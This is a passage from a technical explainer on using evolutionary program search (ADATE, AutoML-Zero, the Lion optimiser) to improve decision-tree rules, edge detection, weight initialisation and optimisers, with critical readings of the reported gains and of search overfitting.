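$$p' = \frac{np + kq}{n + k}$$

Here $p$ is the prediction from below, $q$ is the prediction of the node's own model, and $k$ is 15.

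Huynh measured error as a fraction of the variance in the data, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average. He measured the error on each of 30 datasets using ten-fold cross-validation (ten rounds, each testing on a different tenth of the data) and added up the results.

| Rule and how Huynh evolved it | Total error, old rule | Total error, new rule | Relative change | Datasets improved |
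|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, on California house prices only | 12.284 | 12.273 | −0.09% | 17 |
| Smoothing, one tree per dataset | 12.284 | 12.302 | +0.15% | 14 |
| Smoothing, five trees per dataset | 12.284 | 12.266 | −0.14% | 19 |
| Pruning, five trees per dataset | 11.569 | 11.516 | −0.45% | 14 |

Huynh describes the last two results as improvements of 1.76 and 5.21 per cent, but those figures are the drops in the summed error, 0.0176 and 0.0521, multiplied by 100. The relative improvements are less than a tenth as large.

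The gains are also uneven. One house-price dataset accounts for over 90 per cent of the net gain from the best smoothing rule. The pruning rule did worse on 16 of the 30 datasets, and its gains on three datasets exceed its total net gain. The totals also include datasets that ADATE had used to score candidates.

The rule in the second row is a clear case of search overfitting. It cut the total error from 12.40 to 12.32 on the single split of each dataset that Huynh used in that experiment. Most of the reduction came from one dataset, CASP, where the error fell from 0.842 to 0.771. In cross-validation, the same rule did slightly worse on CASP than the original rule. Huynh had tried to prevent this kind of result by having the evaluation function give no credit for reducing a dataset's error below a threshold. Scoring candidates on five trees per dataset worked better.

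The best smoothing rule turns out to be simple. In Huynh's code the original rule uses $15/n$ as the relative weight of $q$, and the evolved one replaces this with

$$\frac{1}{n} + 20.025\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

For small $x$, $\tanh x$ is close to $x$, so the new weight is about $21/n$ except in tiny leaves. ADATE in effect changed $k$ from 15 to 21. An ordinary tuner trying a few values of $k$ could have found nearly the same rule in far less time.

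The evolved pruning rule gives different results from the old formula. For a node with 100 cases, the old formula multiplies the training error by 1.02 for a model with one parameter, 1.11 for five parameters and 1.50 for twenty. The new rule multiplies it by 1.33, 1.08 and 1.56. It therefore penalises a model that predicts a constant (one parameter) more than a model with five parameters, which seems hard to justify.

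At nodes with at least as many parameters as cases, the starting program multiplied the training error by 10. The evolved program instead returns $27.8/n$ regardless of the training error, which makes the rule depend on the units of measurement. Unless the user first standardizes the data, M5 could build different trees for house prices in dollars and the same prices in thousands of dollars.

### Solvers and edge detectors

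The same approach works on programs that don't learn. Tabu search, for example, looks for a good setting of many yes-or-no variables by flipping one at a time. It temporarily forbids undoing recent flips, which lets it leave a solution that no single flip can improve. A move-selection function decides which variable to flip next. Løkketangen and Olsson evolved this function in *Generating meta-heuristic optimization code using ADATE* (2010), starting from a successful hand-written tabu search. Within fixed iteration limits, the evolved code found the optimal solution to more of the hard test problems than the original did. The comparison was aimed at uses that need a quick answer, and the evolved code might not keep that lead in longer runs.

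In 2013 Olsson and Løkketangen applied ADATE to G2WSAT, a heavily optimised solver for satisfiability problems, in which the task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false values makes every clause of a logical formula true. G2WSAT flips one variable at a time, using a heuristic to choose which. The results, on random formulas with three variables per clause, supported the view that ADATE could produce competitive heuristics even from a starting point that experts had worked on for years.

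The most carefully measured results are for the Canny edge detector, a standard method for finding outlines in images. It first filters the image to reduce noise and measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel. Non-max suppression then thins thick responses to a line. Finally, hysteresis thresholding keeps every pixel above a high threshold, and keeps a pixel above a low threshold only if a chain of such pixels connects it to one above the high threshold.

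In *Improving the Canny Edge Detector Using Automatic Programming*, Magnusson and Olsson (2016) evolved the detector's thresholding step. They scored edge maps by F-measure, which combines the share of detected edges that are real with the share of real edges that are detected. On 200 test images not used in the search, the score rose from 0.606 to 0.618, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (paired t-test, $p \approx 5 \times 10^{-9}$). The best known method for these images scored 0.71 but took much longer to run. The evolved code closed about a ninth of that gap without adding to the computational complexity. Two other 2016 papers by Magnusson and Olsson, on non-max suppression and on the filter, reported gains of 1.9 and 1.4 per cent. The three gains may not add up, since the changes could fix some of the same errors.

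These experiments handled constants better than the tree experiments did. Magnusson and Olsson chose the original detector's noise setting and thresholds by grid search before evolving anything. During evolution they gave each image its own best thresholds, because early runs with shared thresholds had produced programs that used only one of the two thresholds. On the test images, the improvement was larger with shared thresholds than with individual ones, so it did not depend on choosing thresholds for each image.

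Researchers still apply genetic programming to the Canny detector, as in *Canny Genetic Programming (CGP) for Edge Detection* (van Zyl, Nyathi and Pillay, 2026).

### Why these targets suited ADATE

In *Evolutionary Software Improvement for Instruction Set Meta-evolution*, Orlov and Sipper set out conditions for evolving one component of a larger program. The component must be independent enough to fit in a program of reasonable size, and two versions of it must be quick to compare. The rest of the system can be any size.

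All the targets here meet those conditions. The error estimate has two inputs and the smoothing rule has three. Even the Canny function, the longest of them, is a few dozen lines. Each makes a small decision that a fixed program repeats many times, so a slightly better rule can improve the whole result. A poor rule usually lowers the score without breaking the program.

The researchers also reduced the computation needed to score candidates. Huynh grew the M5 trees once and gave them to ADATE as data, so a candidate only had to prune or smooth them. In the Canny experiments, each image came with outlines drawn by about five people. Magnusson and Olsson used only the drawing that agreed best with the others, which cut the evaluation time to about a fifth.

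The targets were also small for a practical reason. Dang explains that in the 2014 version of ADATE, outside code could not call the evolving function, so any algorithm that used that function had to be rewritten in ADATE's small subset of ML.

### The objection that nobody understands the result

Dang thinks evolved improvements have not become popular partly because people usually can't fully understand them, and so can't prove them correct as many researchers would like. For example, the evolved code for the Canny detector visits one of a pixel's eight neighbours twice and uses $h \tanh h$ as a threshold, where $h$ is the high threshold. Magnusson and Olsson describe these changes but do not derive them from any principle.

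A proof of correctness needs a definition of the right answer. Sorting has one, so Dang could check ADATE's sorting program by reasoning about it. A smoothing rule has no such definition beyond good predictions on new data, and as Huynh points out, the human formula had no proof either. Løkketangen and Olsson report that their evolved code gave new insights into the design of search heuristics. Short formulas can also be analyzed after they evolve, and a few lines of algebra show that the evolved smoothing rule is the old one with a larger $k$.

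Still, the human formulas' failures are easier to predict, an advantage that test scores do not measure. C4.5's estimate comes from a known statistical argument, so a user can work out when its assumptions fail. An evolved formula is supported only by its test results, and it can behave strangely in situations that the tests rarely included. Hansen and Olsson's error estimate divides by zero when $c = 0$. Normally $c$ can't be zero when a leaf predicts its most common class, but it could be if another programmer reused the function elsewhere. The evolved Canny code stops listing a pixel's neighbours at the first one outside the image. It starts with the neighbour below and to the right, so it finds none for pixels on the right and bottom borders. This hardly affects the average score because border pixels are a very small part of an image, but it would matter to someone who joins several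 images into a larger one.

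## Weight initialisation in deep networks (2014)

Dang's master's thesis, finished in 2014 and put online in 2018, extended the use of ADATE from decision trees to deep neural networks. ADATE could not write a whole deep-learning program, so Dang looked for a small part that would noticeably improve the rest, and chose the rule that sets the starting weights. A search of several days produced a new rule that made networks learn faster on real images that ADATE had never used. Longer searches produced rules that did better on the search's own data but worse on other data.

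### Choosing the part to rewrite

At the time, the usual way to train a deep network had two stages. Pre-training fitted the layers one at a time, without labels, and ordinary gradient descent then adjusted all of them together. Dang thought pre-training was the most valuable part to improve, but too complex and slow for a first attempt. He went through the alternatives and found an obstacle to each except initialisation:

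| Part of the program | Obstacle | Source of the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Slow and complex | Cost of evaluating candidates |
| Extra terms in the objective | Training needs the gradient of every new term | The neural-network code |
| Activation function | Training needs the gradient of every new function | The neural-network code |
| Regularisers such as dropout | Training has to call them at every step | The 2014 version of ADATE |
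| Momentum schedule | Training has to call it repeatedly | The 2014 version of ADATE |
| Initialisation | None | |

The method's only inherent limit is the computation needed for evaluation, while the other obstacles came from the tools. Dang had written the derivatives of his activation functions by hand, which software that differentiates new code automatically would have made unnecessary. He expected the next version of ADATE to let outside code call the evolving function, and Olsson's group later evolved neurons that run at every step of training.

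Initialisation avoided the restriction because it runs once, before training starts, and outputs only a list of numbers. The candidate computed the weights in ADATE's small subset of ML, and ordinary ML code then trained the network without calling the candidate again. The same approach might have worked for momentum. The schedule in the thesis depends only on the step number, so a candidate could have computed the full list of values in advance.

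### Three rules for the starting weights

Suppose the inputs to a unit are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. The variance of the unit's total input is then the sum of the squares of its incoming weights. If that sum is well below 1, signals shrink from layer to layer. If it is well above 1, tanh units saturate, meaning their outputs are near −1 or 1, where the tanh curve is almost flat and very little gradient passes back.

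Under the standard rule, with its range of $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$, each weight has variance $1/(3n)$, so the squares of a unit's $n$ incoming weights add up to about 1/3. Ignoring the activation functions, five such layers reduce the variance of the signal to 1/243 of what it was. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio described this problem in 2010 and proposed the *normalised* rule, which draws from the range

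$$\pm\frac{\sqrt{6}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}},$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the sizes of the layers on either side. If the two layers are the same size, the squares add up to about 1.

James Martens's *sparse* rule, also from 2010, gives each unit 15 non-zero incoming weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and sets the rest to zero. The squares of these weights add up to about 15 whatever the size of the previous layer. Dang gives two reasons for the design. A unit's total input does not grow with the size of the previous layer, so the unit saturates less easily than if every connection had a weight of that size. Units also respond in more varied ways when each starts with its own small set of inputs.

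The sparse rule had recently produced strong results. Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, used it to train networks of 7 to 11 layers without pre-training. They found that momentum could not train badly initialised networks. However, their experiments on the 7- to 11-layer networks measured only training error, so they did not show whether better starting weights would help on new data.

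Dang therefore checked this before evolving anything. He used MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels, and a network with three hidden layers. After 100 epochs (passes through the training data), the sparse rule had the lowest test error at five of six learning rates. At the remaining rate, 0.01, the standard rule had a slightly lower error, 2.89 per cent against 2.94. But this was the best rate for all three rules, so he repeated the comparison at that rate with five runs per rule. The average errors were 3.08 per cent for the standard rule, 3.12 for the normalised and 2.60 for the sparse. Changing only the starting weights thus removed about a sixth of the errors, enough to make initialisation worth evolving.

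### The TinyDigits proxy

A million evaluations of ten seconds each would occupy one processor for 116 days, so even ten seconds is a long time for each one. MNIST was much too large, and so was USPS, a smaller set of digits from the US Postal Service. Dang therefore made his own dataset, TinyDigits.

He drew three patterns for each digit by hand on an 8×8 grid and added a border to make them 10×10. A program then produced many variants of each pattern by warping it like a rubber sheet, rotating it by up to 15 degrees and changing its height and width by up to 15 per cent. The search used five training sets of 900 images and five validation sets of 600.

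The network had 100 inputs, hidden layers of 80, 80 and 200 units, and 10 outputs, for a total of 32,400 weights. One epoch took about a second, so with a limit of ten seconds, a candidate could have had at most about ten epochs of training. The proxy therefore favoured rules that made a network learn quickly at first, whether or not they led to a better network in the end.

Even this small experiment took a lot of programming. Standard ML had no suitable matrix library, so Dang wrote one, along with a random-number library, a testing tool and the neural-network code. Finding and correcting his mistakes took months.

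### The sparse-3 rule

ADATE started from the sparse rule. The target function returns the non-zero weights for one unit, and fixed code assigns them to randomly chosen incoming connections. Rewritten in ordinary ML notation, the two versions are:

```
(* original *)
fun weights n =
  if n = 0 then [] else normal () :: weights (n - 1)

weights 15

(* evolved: sparse-3 *)
[0.456463462775, ~1.43515478736, tanh (tanh (normal ()))]
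```

Here `normal ()` draws a number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and `~` is ML's minus sign. The original calls `weights` repeatedly to draw 15 random weights. The evolved version has no recursion and returns three weights, two fixed at about 0.456 and −1.435 and one random. Dang named this version sparse-3.

The random weight has an unusual distribution with two peaks. Applying tanh twice squeezes every number into the range −0.76 to 0.76 and pushes many of them towards the ends, so about 39 per cent of draws are more than 0.6 away from zero. The other two weights are the same for every unit, but the units still differ because the fixed code attaches the weights to different connections in each one.

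The sum of squared weights gives a simple way to compare the rules:

| Rule | Non-zero incoming weights | Typical sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | all | 0.33 |
| Normalised, equal layers | all | 1 |
| Sparse-3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Sparse | 15 | 15 |

Sparse-3 keeps the sparse rule's small number of connections, but its signal strength is much closer to that of the normalised rule. This could explain a faster start. With inputs of typical size 1, the total input has a standard deviation of about 3.9 under the sparse rule and 1.6 under sparse-3. The slope of tanh is about 0.002 at 3.9 and 0.15 at 1.6, so much more of the gradient would get through under sparse-3. Dang did not test this explanation.

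If it is right, tuning the constants in the original rule might have achieved much of the gain. The rule uses 15 connections and a standard deviation of 1, and someone could have tried three connections or a smaller deviation. The thesis reports no such comparison, so it shows that ADATE found a good rule, but not that a good rule needed new code.

### Results on MNIST

Dang thought the new rule might suit only TinyDigits, partly because earlier research had warned that occasional very large starting weights could harm deep networks. He tested it on MNIST with networks that had 50 to nearly 300 times as many weights as the one used in the search. For the two older rules, he tuned the learning rate and the strength of the weight penalty. He used no weight penalty with Sparse-3 because the penalty could worsen its results.

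The early results were clearly in its favour. These are the error rates on validation images:

| Network and rule | 1 epoch | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hidden layers, normalised | 8.90% | 4.70% | 3.30% | 2.22% |
| 3 hidden layers, sparse | 8.64% | 3.38% | 2.88% | 2.11% |
| 3 hidden layers, sparse-3 | 6.62% | 2.79% | 2.47% | 1.97% |
| 5 hidden layers, normalised | 7.89% | 3.19% | 2.53% | 2.04% |
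| 5 hidden layers, sparse | 8.46% | 3.28% | 2.61% | 2.02% |
| 5 hidden layers, sparse-3 | 5.35% | 2.29% | 1.85% | 1.76% |

In the deepest network, sparse-3 did better after 20 epochs than either rival did after 50. But by about 100 epochs the rivals had caught up. The final test errors, mostly averages over ten random starts, were nearly equal:

| Hidden layers | Normalised | Sparse | Sparse-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
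| 3 | 1.74% | 1.73% | 1.73% |
| 4 | 1.64% | 1.66% | 1.63% |
| 5 | 1.68% | 1.62% | 1.60% |

The 1.64 per cent is Glorot and Bengio's published result, from a network whose structure Dang did not know. The test set has 10,000 images, so sparse-3's lead over the better of the other two rules was never more than two images. Dang treats the three rules as statistically equivalent in final accuracy.

Sparse-3 would still have helped a good deal if training had been limited to 20 epochs. It also removed the need to tune the weight penalty. Without that penalty, the sparse and normalised rules finished at 1.84 and 1.87 per cent in the smallest network, significantly worse than sparse-3's 1.73. Dang suggests that the new rule's sparsity acts as a regulariser, which is possible, but the zeros are only starting values and training can change them.

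He also tested whether the two constants still suited MNIST by trying 25 combinations of nearby values. The evolved pair gave an error of 1.68 per cent, the second lowest, and he concluded that the constants were close to optimal. The results do not fully support this. The errors of neighbouring combinations differ by as much as 0.2 percentage points with no obvious pattern, so a single good result may be luck. The error, averaged over the five values of the first constant, falls steadily from 1.88 to 1.75 per cent across the range tried for the second. The lowest average is at the edge of the grid, so a better value may well lie outside it.

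### Longer runs and search overfitting

Sparse-3 came from a relatively short run. Dang then let ADATE search for much longer, and it found programs that did very well on TinyDigits but were, in his words, "almost useless" on MNIST. He tried more TinyDigits training sets, larger validation sets and more epochs, but none of these solved the problem.

He next tried to find out what the programs had overfitted to. Testing on MNIST would have changed the network and settings as well as the images, so he stayed with TinyDigits and varied one setting at a time: the network's shape, batch size, learning rate, momentum or weight penalty. Each time, he compared the best program evolved so far with the original sparse rule. The evolved program did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and worse only with one network shape, so it had not overfitted to the training settings.

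That left the images. Dang made two more small datasets. For TinyUSPS he cut the central 10×10 pixels out of the 16×16 postal digits. For compressed MNIST he trained an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input after passing it through a narrow layer, and used the 100 numbers in the narrow layer in place of the image. The table gives mean error over five random starts:

| Dataset | Later evolved program | Sparse-3 | Original sparse rule |
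|---|---|---|---|
| TinyDigits | 3.07% | 3.69% | 3.85% |
| TinyUSPS | 4.62% | 4.45% | 4.22% |
| Compressed MNIST | 3.02% | 2.77% | 2.64% |

The ranking on TinyDigits is exactly reversed on the other two datasets. The later program made 20 per cent fewer errors than the original rule on TinyDigits, but 10 per cent more on TinyUSPS and 14 per cent more on compressed MNIST. On both of those datasets it made more errors than the original from all five random starts, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

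Sparse-3 also lost to the original on both. The margins were small compared with the variation between random starts, and it won or tied from some starts, so these results do not show that it was a bad rule, but they limit what can be concluded from its success on MNIST. Sparse-3's main advantage is speed, which had little effect here because the test ran for up to 100 epochs, and by about that point sparse-3 had lost its lead on MNIST too.

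More TinyDigits data didn't help, probably because every training and validation image was a distortion of one of the same 30 drawings. New sets added distortions but no new handwriting. The search also held out no separate task, so a program that exploited some peculiarity of the drawings would score well on validation images too, and more of those images would only measure that misleading score more precisely.

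### The proposed remedies

Dang's most direct suggestion was to mix TinyDigits with TinyUSPS or compressed MNIST during the search, so that a program would have to do well on several kinds of image to survive. He would have needed other datasets for the final test. He ran out of time before trying this.

He also wanted to replace his matrix code with a standard high-speed library, which he expected to multiply matrices 10 to 100 times faster, and then search on larger or real datasets. The smallest MNIST network has about 51 times as many weights as the TinyDigits network, and its training set has about 56 times as many images. If time is proportional to both, one epoch would take about 48 minutes instead of one second. Even a hundredfold speed-up would only reduce this to nearly half a minute, which is too long for a ten-second evaluation. The faster library would perhaps have made it possible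 to use a few thousand real images, but not all of MNIST.

His other idea was to exploit the overfitting by evolving a rule for one task, without claiming that it works on others. Such a rule would have to save more training time than the several days spent searching for it, which seems plausible only for someone who repeatedly trains similar networks.

### How researchers set starting weights now

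Current language models use simple formulas for the scale of their random weights. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) follows GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in drawing weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02. It uses smaller values in the layers whose output is added to the model's running total, so that the total does not grow too much with depth. For a unit with 768 inputs, the squares of the weights add up to about 0.31, almost the same as under the standard rule of 2014. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), which reports a training run on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text), sets the standard deviation according to the model's width $d$, using $1/\sqrt{d}$ for the input and output tables and $1/\sqrt{2.5d}$ inside the main blocks. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) still uses the normalised rule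 in its experiments, under the name Xavier initialisation.

The exact scale of the initial weights probably matters less than it seemed to in 2013. Modern networks normalise their signals as they run, and *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) links the stability of language models to this normalisation as well as to the starting weights. Even without normalisation, a small four-layer network in *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trained smoothly on MNIST with any initial standard deviation between about 0.01 and 0.1. The random draw seems to matter little too. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of language models, ten at each of five sizes, and found that most developed in very similar ways, with a few outliers.

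The main newer idea is maximal update parameterisation, or μP, which Greg Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021. It sets each layer's starting scale and learning rate together, using formulas that depend on width. As *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains, this keeps the size of each update proportional to that of the weights. For instance, a hidden layer 16 times as wide has a learning rate 16 times smaller. Researchers can therefore find a good rate on a narrow network and scale it for a wide one. Tests have confirmed this for language models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. Even so, *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) describes the older standard approach as still dominant in practice.

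Dang's search was poorly suited to discovering formulas of this kind. The specification he printed, from a later run that started with the normalised rule, used the same network shape for every dataset, so a rule gained little by adapting to width. ADATE could keep the square roots and division already in the starting program, but its list of functions for writing new code included neither. Yang and colleagues instead derived their formulas by analysing mathematically what happens as a network gets wider. Those formulas would not have helped the later evolved programs, though, because μP deals with changes in network size, and the programs kept their advantage in five of the six network shapes tested but lost it when the images changed.

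## Evolving whole learning algorithms and optimisers (2020–2023)

Dang's search could rewrite only one function, which ran once before training began. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), from Google, evolved the model, its starting weights and its learning rule together, beginning with an empty program. It mostly reinvented known methods. In 2023, Chen and colleagues returned to evolving a single part, the optimiser, but aimed to improve the training of very large models. Their search produced Lion, an optimiser that other groups have since compared with carefully tuned alternatives.

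### Programs that start empty

A candidate in AutoML-Zero consists of three functions. `Setup` runs once and puts starting values in memory. `Predict` receives the inputs of one example and writes a prediction to a fixed memory slot. `Learn` then receives the correct answer and may change anything in memory. Fixed code alternates `Predict` and `Learn` over the training examples, then runs `Predict` alone on validation examples to score the candidate.

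Each line of a candidate program applies one operation to numbers, vectors or matrices in memory and stores the result. Real and colleagues chose 65 operations that a student might learn in school before calculus. The set includes addition, sine, maximum and matrix multiplication but no derivatives, so a program that learns by gradient descent has to compute the gradient from these operations.

All three functions start empty. The search follows the same cycle of copying, mutating and deleting that Chen and colleagues later used, but it typically picks each parent from ten programs rather than two, and a mutation can also replace every line of one function with random ones. Because each cycle deletes the oldest program, even the best one disappears unless the search keeps copying it.

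### Thousands of candidates a second

Working programs are extremely rare in this space. On linear regression with eight inputs, one of the easiest learning problems, random search found only one acceptable program in $10^7$, even when restricted to the necessary operations and to functions of the right length. Evolution was five times as efficient, and its advantage grew on harder problems. In a blog post also titled *AutoML-Zero*, Real and Liang (2020) reported that accurate programs could be as rare as one in $10^{12}$ and that evolution could be tens of thousands of times faster than random search.

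The proxy tasks were therefore tiny. Each task was to distinguish two classes of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A random matrix compressed each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. The ten classes form 45 pairs, and 100 compressions of each pair made 4,500 tasks. The search used 36 of the pairs, and Real and colleagues kept the other nine for choosing among the best algorithms it found.

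Many mutations don't change how a program behaves, for example because they add a line whose result no other line uses. To avoid scoring the same algorithm repeatedly, the search first trains each new program on 10 examples and validates it on 10 more. It truncates the 20 predictions, combines them into a fingerprint and looks for that fingerprint among 100,000 stored ones. If it finds a match, it reuses the old score. The new program still joins the population, because code that has no effect now may matter after another mutation. This check made the search four times as fast. It could occasionally treat two different algorithms as the same, since a change whose effect builds up slowly might not alter the first few predictions.

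Stopping weak candidates partway through training, an idea related to ADATE's staged tests, gave another fivefold speed-up. Each processor core then handled 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second. The largest experiments used 10,000 cores, which at the lower rate would process 8.6 trillion programs in five days. A single evaluation in the Lion search could take 20 minutes, enough time for one core to process 2.4 million of these programs at the same rate.

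### The reinvented neural network

Real and colleagues first tested the system on data with a known solution. They generated the correct answers with "teacher" networks, which had eight inputs, eight hidden units and random weights. When the search used a single teacher, the evolved program simply contained that teacher's weights as constants. With many teachers, up to 100, no fixed weights could work, and evolution produced a program that learns them. With readable names, it is:

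```
Setup:    W, u = small random numbers
          rate = a constant

Predict:  z = W · x                    # totals of the hidden units
          h = max(0, z)                # rectifier
          p = u · h                    # prediction

Learn:    active = 1 where z > 0, else 0
          d = rate * (y - p) * active
          W = W + outer(d * u, x)      # correct the first layer
          u = u + d                    # correct the second layer
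```

The evolved program is a two-layer network trained by a flawed version of backpropagation. It changes `W` exactly as gradient descent requires, but its change to `u` depends only on whether each hidden unit responded. The exact change would be proportional to `h`, which measures how strongly each unit responded.

In the main experiment, 13 of 20 searches on the CIFAR-10 tasks produced a program that beat a hand-written two-layer network on the held-out pairs of classes. Real and colleagues took the best program, retuned its constants and tested it on full-size images. It classified 84.1 per cent correctly, against 82.2 for the two-layer network and 77.7 for a linear model. The comparison was unusually fair, because they tuned both baselines with as much computing power as they had spent on finding and tuning the evolved program. The evolved program was also more accurate than both baselines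 on three other image datasets.

To see why it worked, they removed one technique at a time and retuned the rest:

| Technique in the evolved program | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting with the sum of the weights from all training steps | 4.11 points |
| Multiplying pairs of inputs together | 1.46 points |
| Scaling every gradient to the same length | 1.20 points |
| Adding random noise to the inputs | 0.16 points |

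Researchers already knew all four techniques, in these or similar forms. The hand-written network used none of them, and they also helped when Real and colleagues added them to simpler programs. Adding weight averaging to the network might have closed much of the two-point gap. Real and Liang wrote that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms".

Evolution also adapted a program to its task. In three further experiments the search started from the reinvented network and faced a particular difficulty. Each experiment had 30 runs, and so did a control without the difficulty:

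| Difficulty | Technique that appeared | Runs | Control runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples, not 800 | Noise added inside the rectifier | 8 | 0 |
| 10 passes through the data, not 100 | A falling learning rate | 30 | 3 |
| Ten classes, not two | A learning rate computed from the average weight | 24 | 0 |

Adding noise is a sensible way to avoid memorising a small dataset, and a falling learning rate lets a short run start fast and finish accurately. Nobody knows why the third technique helps. One program lowered its learning rate by replacing it with its arctangent after every example. From a starting value of 0.37, the rate falls to about 0.12 after 100 examples and 0.014 after 8,000, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples.

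### How much the set-up gave away

In the experiment with teacher networks, Real and colleagues supplied much of the solution in advance. They allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs, three in `Predict` and eight in `Learn`, and fixed the lengths of these functions at three and nine lines. Evolution had to arrange the operations but did not have to find them in a long list. These limits left $3^3 \times 8^9$, or about 3.6 billion, possible sequences of operations. With the 58 operations of the main experiment, the same 12 lines would allow $58^{12}$, about 400 billion times as many. The eight operations in `Learn` included the two most distinctive parts of backpropagation, the outer product and the step function that gives the slope of the rectifier.

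The main experiment lifted those restrictions, and programs that compute gradients still appeared, though the fixed code around them helped somewhat. That code separated predicting from learning and used a standard formula, the sigmoid, to convert each output into a probability. The slope of the usual loss with respect to the output is then the prediction minus the correct answer, so a program needs only one subtraction to start gradient descent.

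The set-up also excluded methods that compare examples within a batch, because programs handled one example at a time. Programs had no loops, so evolution had to discover each layer of a deep network separately.

The programs also came to rely on particular features of the small proxy tasks. Some used the length of a certain vector as the learning rate, which happened to be a good value on those tasks. On larger images the length changed and accuracy collapsed. Real and colleagues had to find such lines by hand and replace them with tunable constants.

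They also tried searching on two kinds of image, a version of the remedy that Dang had proposed but never tested. When half the processors used MNIST digits and exchanged programs with the rest, the share of runs that beat a plain network on unseen CIFAR-10 tasks rose from 13 to 27 per cent. With only 30 runs of each kind, the increase could be due to chance. None of another 30 runs that searched only on MNIST succeeded.

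### From AdamW to Lion

Chen and colleagues started their search from AdamW rather than an empty program. Their system recognised equivalent programs before running them by tracing how each output depends on the inputs and giving every distinct computation its own code number. By the end of a search, about 89 per cent of new programs matched one already scored. This check needs no training, but it misses programs that reach the same result by different formulas, such as $m/\sqrt{m^2}$ and $\text{sign}(m)$.

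The trace also showed which lines had no effect on the output. Late in a search, these made up about 70 per cent of the code. The system skipped them when running a program but kept them as material for later mutations, much like ADATE's neutral steps.

Search results varied widely in quality, so Chen and colleagues ran five searches and then started another round from the best program. The whole effort took about 3,000 chip-days. To weed out programs that worked well only on the proxy tasks, they tested programs on progressively larger ones. A program that beat the baseline on a task ten times larger than the proxy went on to one 100 times larger than the proxy, and so on.

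The program that became Lion had 21 lines. Automatic pruning cut it to 12, and people reduced those to six:

| In the evolved program | What people did with it |
|---|---|
| Limits on the gradient's size, then its arcsine | Removed, with no loss of quality |
| $m/\sqrt{m^2}$ | Rewritten as $\text{sign}(m)$ |
| Two blends of gradient and momentum, with constants 0.9 and 1.109 | Rewritten with a single stored average |
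| The hyperbolic cosine of the update | Removed, because the next step overwrites it |

The third change shortened the period over which the algorithm averages gradients. Multiplying the two evolved constants gives 0.998, so the evolved program averages over more than 500 steps. Lion's default is 0.99, which gives an average over roughly the last 100 steps.

### One step of Lion

For each weight $w$, Lion stores one number, the momentum $m$. Given the gradient $g$, it computes

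$$c = \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g$$
$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,\big(\text{sign}(c) + \lambda w\big)$$
$$m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)\,g$$

where $\text{sign}(c)$ is 1 if $c$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. The defaults are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. The term $\lambda w$ is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero.

Take $w = 0.5$, $m = 0.02$ and $g = -0.3$, with $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$:

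- $c = 0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times (-0.3) = -0.012$, so the sign is −1.
- $w$ becomes $0.5 - 0.001 \times (-1 + 0.5) = 0.5005$.
- $m$ becomes $0.99 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times (-0.3) = 0.0168$.

The large new gradient sets the direction of this step but hardly changes the momentum. If the next gradient is a small 0.01, $c$ is about 0.016 and the weight moves back down. With a single constant of 0.99, $c$ would have been 0.0168 in the first step, so the new gradient would not have changed its sign. With a single constant of 0.9, the momentum would have turned negative and the second step would have moved the weight in the same direction as the first. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a small image model reached 79.5 per cent accuracy with Lion, 78.2 with either single constant and 78.9 with AdamW.

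Apart from weight decay, every weight moves by exactly $\alpha$, whether its gradient is large or tiny. These steps are larger overall than AdamW's, so Lion needs a learning rate 3 to 10 times smaller. Lion also stores half as many averages as AdamW. In one experiment, this cut the number of chips needed to hold the model during training from 16 to 8.

### The original gains

Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimiser. The gains were clearest on vision transformers, a type of image model:

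| Model | Usual optimiser | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an older design | 76.3% | 76.5% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| The same, with heavily varied training images | 80.1% | 80.8% |
| BASIC-L, a very large model trained on images and text | 85.7% | 88.3% |

All four figures are ImageNet accuracies. Lion also matched AdamW's final quality on one image-generation task in 2.3 times fewer steps, and Google used it in a system that predicts clicks on search ads.

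Lion's results on language were mixed from the start. It matched AdamW's result in half the steps when training a 731-million-parameter model on a collection of books. On a much larger dataset, models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of AdamW. The Lion-trained models scored slightly higher on question-answering and similar tests, but Chen and colleagues say that prediction quality is arguably the more reliable measure.

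Lion's performance depends strongly on batch size, the number of examples used to compute each gradient. Taking the sign turns even a mostly noisy gradient into a full-sized step, and larger batches reduce the noise. The best batch size for a vision transformer was 256 with AdamW and 4,096 with Lion. The proxy tasks used batches of 64, so the search did not select for performance with large batches.

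### Lion against tuned rivals

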